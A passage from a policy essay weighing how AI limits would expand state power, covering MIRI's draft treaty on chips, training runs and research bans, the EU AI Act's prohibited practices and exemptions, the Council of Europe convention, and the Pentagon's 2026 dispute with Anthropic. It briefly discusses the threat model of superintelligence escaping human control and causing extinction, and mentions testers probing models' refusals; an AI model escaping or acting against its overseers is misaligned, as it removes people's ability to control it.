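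Published weights can make the chip limit irrelevant sooner than any of these figures suggest, because someone who downloads a dangerous model can run it without having to train it. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Leicht expects in *Locked Down* (2026) that, unless someone intervenes, the risks of today's leading models will eventually come from open models on consumer hardware. A limit on training can delay this by preventing the model from being built. Once the model is on people's own computers, the government has to tolerate some violations or check those computers. How many violations it can tolerate depends on how much harm a single violation can do.

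## What a treaty holding back general AI would have to monitor

Researchers at MIRI have written what is probably the most detailed treaty text for holding back general AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They start from the premise that a government cannot tolerate any violations if a single one could kill everyone. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People could go on using existing models and building narrow ones. The researchers admit that the political will for this does not exist yet.

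The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot measure that ability before it is used, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they are really doing.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. Its director could change the limits on training, chips and research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads control more widely, with a 15-member council that decides most things by majority vote.

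### Training runs and the chips behind them

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run before it starts, hand over the code, and let officials examine the training data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Both thresholds are a thousand times lower than those in Aguirre's plan.

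By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. These would stay legal, because many have public weights that nobody could recall. But the draft forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an old model further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training computation, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

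The number of operations doesn't show whether a model is narrow or general, so the draft allows exemptions for large narrow models. The technical body may permit activities that its director considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations under supervision. In practice, officials would decide which large models count as narrow.

The chip rules are meant to stop people from secretly doing forbidden training. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s, using fast, low-precision arithmetic at half the chips' maximum speed, could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴.

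Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a supervised building and use them remotely. Governments would register the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give two weeks' notice and get approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

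Inside the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. They would mainly need to distinguish training from running an existing model. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so slow cables between them might prevent it. These checks needn't reveal users' prompts, but they give the technical body a lot of coercive power, since it can order operators to switch chips off whenever it can't verify their use. The draft also allows mechanisms for the council to disable chips remotely.

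### How police and spies would find the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track from the few factories that make them. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and they assign the search for existing chips to domestic police and intelligence agencies. Their appendix on locating chips rates eleven methods for clusters of different sizes. Reporting is compulsory for all clusters above the limit, and the table lists the other methods the appendix rates as very useful within a country.

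| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Target for registration | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 | Satellite and aerial images, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | Payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
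| 1 | Never | None |

The smaller a cluster is, the more its detection depends on police work rather than technical means. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much power as a town and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car. To find a cluster that small, officers might pose as buyers or sellers of chips, or question data-centre technicians and the people who install cooling systems. Governments could also require location tracking on any chip that receives security or performance updates, although an owner could avoid this by not updating.

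A limit of 16 chips affects many more organizations than the few dozen firms that dominate the supply chain, including universities, start-ups and companies that bought a few servers. Scher and colleagues expect finding clusters to become quite difficult below 100 chips, and they don't seem to have settled how long the search would take. Their treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. They also say officials might later have to lower the limit to eight chips.

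### Why the draft also restricts research

Better algorithms keep lowering the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, so Scher and colleagues fear that a limit on chips alone would eventually have to cover home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computer and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. A research ban is therefore partly an attempt to avoid mass surveillance, because governments would monitor a limited number of researchers now instead of everyone later.

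Progress can also come suddenly. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress in one step. After another improvement of that size, slightly more than two chips could do the work of 16, and inspectors might have no warning. Someone might also develop a different kind of AI that never needed large clusters.

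The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on training spread across many small sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or host. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

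That condition may be hard to apply, because researchers often can't know in advance how widely useful a method will be. The transformer, for example, began as a better way to translate between languages. An official reviewing that proposal in 2017 could reasonably have approved it as narrow research. To avoid the same mistake, officials would have to restrict much work that looks narrow, and the draft lets them redraw the boundaries as conditions change.

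### What Article IX permits

Article IX of the draft sets out how governments would check compliance with the research ban. Each country would have to have an agency that keeps in contact with researchers working near the forbidden topics, punishes violations, and receives reports from people who make a forbidden discovery by accident. For international checks, the article suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment status, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. It also allows for other methods.

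The interviews and employment checks would cover people who used to work on restricted topics as well as people who now work in "adjacent areas". Most of the former researchers would have done nothing illegal, since their work was lawful at the time. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It would also have officials monitor researchers' whereabouts, which is plainly surveillance as well as verification. A change of employer can at least be a sign that a secret project is hiring. From a record of where someone spends each evening, officials would learn almost nothing about whether that person has improved a training algorithm, but a great deal about the rest of their life.

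How many people the plan would affect depends on what "adjacent" means. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The plan looks manageable if it covers only the 5,000, but if officials treated most conference participants as working in adjacent areas, tracking them would require a permanent bureaucracy.

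Under the draft, the United States and China would also each verify compliance through their own intelligence agencies, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites or lawful interception of signals. The technical body would have to give both governments all the information it receives, unfiltered, which could include an American company's records or an interview with a Chinese researcher. Countries could also demand inspections of suspected sites at short notice, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an inspection would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely even more on espionage.

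### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's first author, examines the research ban in more detail. It catalogues 28 mechanisms and warns that some may prove undesirable. Five, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. The paper groups the mechanisms by whether they deal with covert projects, declared organisations, declared chips or the spread of dangerous technology. The table regroups them by whom or what the enforcer would observe, though several could fit in more than one row.

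| What the enforcer observes | Mechanisms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and models | Reviewing training runs for new methods; reviewing training data; classifying chip activity; allowing only approved models on chips; testing models for unexplained improvements; preventing the training of models that can do AI research | 6 |
| Firms | AI review of code; resident auditors; checks on chip-design software; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; records available on request; security for capable models; security for algorithms and data | 8 |
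| Known researchers and officials | Intelligence gathering on known targets; interviews; lie detectors; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces without personal devices; registration of research plans; review before publication | 7 |
| Potentially anyone | Intelligence gathering to find unknown targets; search warrants; sting operations; monitoring what people and AI systems write to each other | 4 |
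| Nobody directly | Channels for whistleblowers; public warnings from leaders; education of researchers | 3 |

Half of the mechanisms monitor machines or firms, and several could reveal fairly little. For example, an AI reviewer could read a company's code and tell inspectors only about apparent violations. But these methods mostly work on organisations and chips that the authorities already know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find covert projects. An agency without a suspect has to search the communications or finances of many innocent people to find one.

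Known researchers would face some of the most personal checks. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on their work devices, and agencies could question people close to them. Scher also suggests research into lie detection, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He thinks that even a weak signal could justify a closer look. If violations are rare, this would not be worthwhile. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and that a lie detector catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 16 violators and almost 2,000 innocent people, so more than 99 percent of the researchers given a closer look would be innocent.

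Small research clusters make such methods tempting. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less than the capacity of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s are half the draft's limit for unmonitored chips, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of its reporting threshold. At the speed the draft assumes, eight H100s could perform that many operations in a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

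A ban could also work without inspectors finding every secret group. Many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. If it tried to use a large monitored cluster, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in its code. The people with the skills to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and most of them would presumably obey the law. Scher informally guesses that criminalising the work would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

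AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. Scher argues that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people closely. This seems right for a system that works alone in a laboratory, since it presumably has no private life to protect, and inspectors could examine everything it does. But one of his mechanisms would scan all the work of models capable of restricted research, including what users type. If the public uses the same models, monitoring the AI means monitoring its users, even if software reads the text first and passes only suspicious cases to a person.

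AI systems that do research would also be harder to find than human researchers. Anyone can copy a model, and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, so investigators can look for either. Once AI can replace the experts, a project needs only chips, and a list of human researchers loses most of its value. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early. If a model that can automate AI research already exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, which would take more invasive measures.

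### Whether the present course is more authoritarian

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could use central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. In his later paper, Scher adds political repression and the suppression of legitimate research to these dangers. The team argues that the present course is far riskier. If a private company builds a superintelligence that follows orders, one to ten people might control it, and they could gain enough economic and military power to rule permanently. A halt would allow time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

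This is a serious argument, but it assumes that someone can control the superintelligence, and the main reason for the treaty is that nobody knows how to. If nine out of ten superintelligences would escape human control, at most one in ten could lead to the human dictatorship that the reply warns about, though the other nine might cause human extinction. Someone who holds this view has an excellent reason to accept the treaty, because it could prevent extinction, but a much weaker reason to think that it would leave people freer than the present course. Someone who expects superintelligence to be controllable should take the warning about dictatorship more seriously, but might also prefer rules about who may command such a system to a ban on building it.

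The reply also does not address what governments can do with the AI they already have. The draft leaves existing models running and encourages narrow applications, which include face recognition and the automatic analysis of phone calls. Limits on training would not stop a government from using these on the researchers it has to track. A halt would prevent the most extreme concentration of power, but a state could still become more oppressive with present technology.

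The treaty can also be compared with narrower versions of itself, not only with the present course. Governments could adopt the limits on large clusters without the employment checks, or check researchers' published work without recording where the researchers go. These versions would catch fewer violations. Scher and colleagues argue that chip controls would fail without a research ban, and they may be right, but that doesn't show that each method in Article IX justifies the burden it puts on the people it covers.

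The proposed safeguards are multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Multilateral control can restrain the technical body, because either leading power can veto its decisions. It is less useful to a researcher whose own government abuses the new agency, since the other governments on the council want that agency to be strict. The draft protects whistleblowers fairly well, with a ban on retaliation and a promise of asylum for them and their families. For everyone else, Article IX provides proportionate penalties and some confidentiality, but no independent body to hear a researcher's appeal. Because the agreement has no end date, these arrangements could outlast the governments that agreed to them.

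### The case against arms control

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, have a different objection to any such treaty, which is that they expect China to cheat. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American courts would enforce the rules against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers could ignore them. They compare the cheating they expect with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements. If they are right, the treaty would enlarge the state in countries that obey it without limiting AI elsewhere.

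They also consider AI impossible to inspect, since a model can switch from lawful to criminal work without any change in the equipment that an inspector counts. (A footnote says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article.) This is a good objection to a treaty that restricts how AI is used, but it is much weaker against the MIRI draft, which counts chips and training operations and mostly ignores what people do with existing models. The prediction of cheating is harder to answer because, although large data centres are difficult to hide, a government that wanted to conceal small clusters could obstruct the police work needed to find them.

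Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny AI technology to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their proposed controls cover hardware, cloud access, software, the movement of skilled people and "the chips already in the wild". This would spare American laboratories visits from Chinese inspectors. But cloud companies would have to identify their customers, and someone would have to locate chips that smugglers have already moved. They mention a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Controls on skilled people could also require officials to track where researchers work, much as Article IX does.

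Unilateral controls can also leave officials a lot of discretion. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a vaguely worded letter demanding that it treat its newest models as subject to export controls. It was unclear whether the controls covered the models, their use or both, and Anthropic withdrew the models from public release. The department did not need a treaty, inspectors in the company's data centres or a file on its researchers to do this. Dodge and Hochberg make a reasonable case that a treaty could fail, but their alternative would also give the state more information and more power to compel.

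### One international project instead of many inspectors

Another way to reduce the monitoring would be to let only a single international organisation build the most advanced AI. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare this "International Monopoly" with two alternatives. One is intrusive monitoring of AI development in every country. The other is a regime modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a few powers keep the technology and deny it to others. They conclude that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. They don't claim to know which option is most feasible.

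The claim that a monopoly would need less monitoring than a worldwide halt is plausible. An organisation well ahead of everyone else could perhaps tolerate a small secret project, because the project would still be far behind. Under a worldwide halt, nobody would have such a lead, so enforcers would have to watch every group that might cross the line. But the monopoly's advantage would shrink if a small team could catch up quickly by finding a better algorithm or stealing a model's weights. The monopoly might then need much the same checks on chips and researchers as those in the MIRI draft.

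Governments would also have to trust the organisation. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that powerful states tend to fear that rivals will capture such a body or cheat on it. They find no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The MIRI draft has the same problem, but it would require the United States and China only to stop together. A monopoly would require them to hand over the lead.

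A monopoly would continue to develop general AI and decide who may use it, so it would not confine AI to specific tasks either. Citizens might face less monitoring, but they would depend on an organisation with no competitor. A government that gained control of that organisation would also control its general AI, which would give it far more power than a list of researchers would. Scher and colleagues may face this difficulty later, since one of their possible conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

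## Bans on particular uses, and the exemptions states give themselves

The state enforces limits on chips, training runs and research against private people, but a use ban can also restrain the state itself. If a legislature forbids the police to predict crimes from personality profiles, officers lose one way of learning about citizens and one pretext for stopping them. Checking that the police obey means examining their software and records, which doesn't require more surveillance of the public.

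The argument that limits on AI enlarge the state therefore applies mostly to limits on private parties. Enforcers may have to monitor or lock police computers too, but the state already owns them.

Bans on state uses of AI have a different weakness. The governments that write them can exempt the uses they most want. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best example because its single list of bans covers both companies and governments.

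### Ten forbidden practices

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices, which the compliance company Modulos summarises in *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, adds two more from 2 December 2026. The middle column of the table gives a rough judgement of who is most likely to want to engage in each practice.

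| Forbidden practice | Mainly restrains | Notable exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm | Companies | |
| Exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, disabled people or the poor | Companies | |
| Social scoring that leads to disproportionately bad treatment | Both | |
| Predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime | Police | Tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
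| Collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Companies, including those that sell to the police | |
| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Employers and schools | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Both | Some sorting of biometric data by law enforcement |
| Identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement | Police | Three purposes, with authorisation |
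| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people (from December 2026) | Companies | Explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material (from December 2026) | Companies | Authorities and testers with a lawful reason |

The list avoids one of the worst problems of use bans, the need to look into private homes, because the Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home may be committing a crime under national law, but AI inspectors don't have to detect it.

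The two new bans do, however, give companies a reason to watch their users. A company may not sell a system that is meant to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without reasonable safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, detecting abuse and, for companies that run the system themselves, tracking and reporting misuse. A service that legitimately produces intimate images also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, so it will hold a record of who agreed to what kind of picture. Data protection law covers all of this, and the state doesn't receive the records automatically, but an inspector may have grounds to ask for them.

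The ban on child abuse material also contains an exemption for the state. It does not apply where national law recognises a lawful reason, and the regulation's preamble mentions authorities that generate such material to investigate or prosecute crime, as well as people who test whether a system complies. An exemption for testers is hard to avoid, because they can hardly find out whether a model will refuse to generate such material without trying to make it do so. How much the exemption permits authorities to do will depend on national law.

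### Cameras that the police may switch on

The exceptions matter most for remote biometric identification, which means working out who someone is from a distance, typically by comparing a face on camera with a database. The Act's ban on doing this in real time covers only law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers' faces has to comply with the GDPR instead.

The police may still use live identification to look for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out the other two exceptions. The police may use live identification to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or safety, or a present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to search for suspects in certain offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years.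 An annex lists sixteen kinds of offence, from murder and terrorism to drug trafficking and environmental crime.

"Foreseeable" is a much looser standard than "imminent". A terrorist attack in a large capital city is arguably foreseeable on most days, so the limit depends heavily on the person who must approve the search.

According to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, the police need authorisation from a court or from an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they may begin without it, provided they request it within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete what they collected. They must also normally assess the effects on fundamental rights first, and limit the search to particular times, places and people. The police can use this exemption only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. Otherwise the full ban applies.

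These conditions limit officials' discretion over when to act much more than they limit what the police are equipped to do. To find one missing child in a live video feed, the software has to measure every face that passes the camera. A state that wants to use the exceptions has to buy the cameras and software beforehand, and they stay in place afterwards. Julian Sanchez's warning about cameras installed in homes but used only with a warrant applies here, although a station concourse is less private than a living room.

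The Act's protection is weaker for recorded video, where it does not forbid the police to search for a face. It treats the software as "high-risk", a category of permitted systems with extra duties, and generally lets the police ask for approval up to 48 hours after starting to use it on a suspect. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For older systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline is August 2030. Until the duties apply, police who want to identify demonstrators from recorded video have to follow data protection rules and national law, and the Act adds little to those requirements.

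### What the inspectors may demand

Enforcing the Act gives officials considerable power over companies. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, the kind of agency that checks whether toys and electrical goods are safe. The European Commission's online page *Article 74* gives the current text of their powers over high-risk AI. Developers must give the authorities full access to documentation and to training and testing data, as far as their task requires it. The authorities may see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

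A state with access to training data can learn about citizens as well as companies. The hospital in the earlier discussion of purpose limitation, which trained a model on its patients' voices, might have to open those recordings to inspectors. A rule on products therefore carries some surveillance risk, though inspecting one data set is much less intrusive than continuous collection.

The Act requires data protection authorities, or bodies with similar guarantees of independence, to inspect most high-risk systems used by police, border agencies and courts. This is sensible because an interior ministry should not supervise its own software. The penalties are less even-handed, since a company that uses a forbidden practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies.

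Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, after asking them for documents or testing their models. Through its AI Office, it also supervises products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 75a, which the Digital Omnibus added, lets AI Office officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, they can ask the national police for help. A company that still refuses may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily income for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for one with an income of €10 billion a year.

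Several checks limit these powers. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must obtain it. The judge may ask whether the planned coercion is arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office must publish its decisions, and it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. This restriction on use directly addresses function creep, and few of the proposals for limiting AI contain a rule as plain.

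The same article lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data that officials consider necessary to judge compliance. In an investigation of whether a chatbot produces forbidden images, this could presumably include users' prompts. Officials could often judge compliance just as well with a narrower order, perhaps for a random sample with the names removed, but the article leaves that choice to them.

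The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, reported in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that no authority had announced any action over a forbidden practice. It also found that responsibility was scattered among many national bodies. The European Union cites slow progress in setting up national oversight as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

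An absence of cases could mean that companies dropped the forbidden products or that nobody looked for them. National authorities must report to the Commission every year on forbidden practices that occurred and what they did about them, and those reports should eventually make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

### Where the Act stops

Under Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, none of the Act's rules apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

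Recital 24 in the preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to each country and that public international law has special rules for military matters. These are sound reasons. The EU has no general authority over its members' intelligence services, and a product safety law would be an odd place to regulate warfare. Letting outside inspectors examine how an intelligence service finds foreign agents may also help those agents avoid detection.

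But the boundary is difficult to draw, most obviously in cases of terrorism. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, warns that the exclusion adds legal uncertainty to an already complicated field. If police use live facial recognition to prevent an attack, they are enforcing the law and need authorisation. If an intelligence service does so with a system reserved for national security, none of the Act's conditions apply, even though the same cameras could be recording the same crowd.

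The word "exclusively" provides some protection, since the Act still applies to a system that the ordinary police also use. But outsiders can insist that it applies only if they know who uses the system, which is often secret. The exclusion therefore gives governments the most freedom in the area where citizens are least able to find out how the state uses AI.

The bans on police uses also have a weaker legal basis than the others. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, separates the bans based on the EU's internal market powers from those on law enforcement uses, which rest on the EU's powers over data protection. Ireland and Denmark have partial opt-outs from EU rules in that second area, so some of the limits on police do not fully bind them.

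### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty focuses first on the state. Governments that join must apply it to their public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government may apply the same obligations or choose different measures that serve the treaty's purpose. The EU's AI Act has nearly the opposite emphasis, since it began as a product law and treats the police as one kind of user among many.

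The Convention's members have to consider whether certain uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law that they need a moratorium or a ban. Each government decides this for itself, and the Convention contains no list of forbidden practices. Governments must report to a conference of the members and have some effective domestic oversight, but the Convention does not create inspectors who could visit a data centre.

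The Convention's exemptions are at least as broad as the Act's. National defence is outside its scope, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It adds that those activities should respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations, which is a useful reminder of obligations that already existed. The Convention places few demands on citizens and gives the state hardly any new power, but it also does little to stop a government that wants to use AI against its population and cites security as the reason.

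Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, regards such exemptions as typical of international agreements. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026), she proposes binding multilateral rules requiring states to respect private communications when they use AI. She would allow the security exception only for national defence, and never for wars of aggression, but governments that have just given themselves a wide exemption may be reluctant to narrow it.

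### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the law exempts the military, a company might still limit how the military uses its product through conditions in the contract. In 2026 the US government showed how it may respond to such conditions.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy specifically for government customers. That September, the department insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

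In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of endangering national security. In March the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. According to Irion, the department made a deal with OpenAI instead, and within days OpenAI was promising safeguards in its own contract against surveillance of Americans.

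Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first on 26 March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports her finding that the department was punishing the company for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she struck down that designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

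The challenge to the Section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

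Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

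### The government's case and the company's

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, defended the government's position in April by saying that control over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). American voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The department's demand also covered only lawful uses. An officer who relies on a model in combat has good reason to worry that it might refuse an order because of a rule its maker wrote.

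This worry persuaded the majority in Washington. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into the model. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges could therefore say that they did not disagree with the San Francisco ruling, which concerned the government's motives under another law.

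Anthropic's lawyers reply that a customer who dislikes a product can choose not to buy it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports their argument that Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures before using a label normally reserved for companies from adversary countries. In the request for a rehearing, they add that the majority's reading of the statute could apply to every government contractor. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also thought the majority had misread the statute, which in her view doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

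The government is entitled to choose another supplier, since no company has a right to sell to the army on its own terms. The government also has some reason to care what software its contractors use, because that software can end up in military systems. Secretly changing a model would be sabotage, but Anthropic had announced its two conditions and negotiated over them for months. A department that knows about a restriction in advance can plan around it or go elsewhere, as this one did.

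The procedure is worrying regardless of who is right about the statute. Anthropic argues that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that it was entitled to. According to the company's petition, the majority treated the procedural failures as harmless because a hearing would not have changed his decision. If courts applied that reasoning widely, an official could skip a hearing as long as he had firmly made up his mind. If the company's account is right, the designation was also extraordinary by the standard in Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight Institute essay, because it was precautionary and bypassed normal procedures.

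### What a seller can hold a state to

A contract with a government customer is in some ways an ideal limit on state power. It needs no inspectorate, gives the government no new information about anyone, and restricts only the customer. It can also cover military uses that the AI Act and the Convention leave out.

Any customer can take its money to a competitor, but the state can also restrict the seller's business with other companies. Anthropic's two conditions did not stop the department from seeking a model without them. The company may yet win in court, but the government had already begun replacing Claude, and other suppliers could see what they might lose by a similar refusal. Purchasing laws that have nothing to do with limiting AI thus gave the state leverage over AI companies. Later in the year, the government also put pressure on Anthropic through export controls.

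A contract term is also hard to enforce when the customer's work is secret, because the supplier may never learn that an agency has used its model to analyse a million phone calls. Irion therefore expects such terms to be ineffective, and thinks that only restrictions built into the model would be a reliable deterrent. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes built-in restrictions risky for the seller. The judges relied on the fact that Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude, so a seller with an effective technical limit may be easier to designate as a supply-chain risk than one whose limit exists only in the contract.

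Private limits also cover only what the seller chooses to include. Anthropic's condition on surveillance protected Americans but not foreigners abroad, and Irion points out that US constitutional law does little for them either. The company had also given up its other restrictions during the negotiations. That may have been reasonable in a business deal, but people protected only by a contract can lose that protection in ways they couldn't if it were a legal right.

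The demand for "all lawful uses" would have mattered much less if Congress had already banned the uses in dispute. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would apply to every supplier, so the department could not avoid it by switching from Claude to another model. It would also answer the government's best argument, because elected representatives would have set the limit instead of a company. Someone outside the chain of command would still have to check that soldiers and officials obeyed the statute, and would need access to classified work to do so. Neither the AI Act's inspectors nor Anthropic had that access.

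## What happened to enforcement powers in earlier regimes

Past regimes provide a test of the warning that governments extend their enforcement powers. Governments have restricted chemicals, cash, encryption software and nuclear tests, and each time they had to decide how closely to watch the people who might break the rule. They later used the resulting powers in very different ways.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

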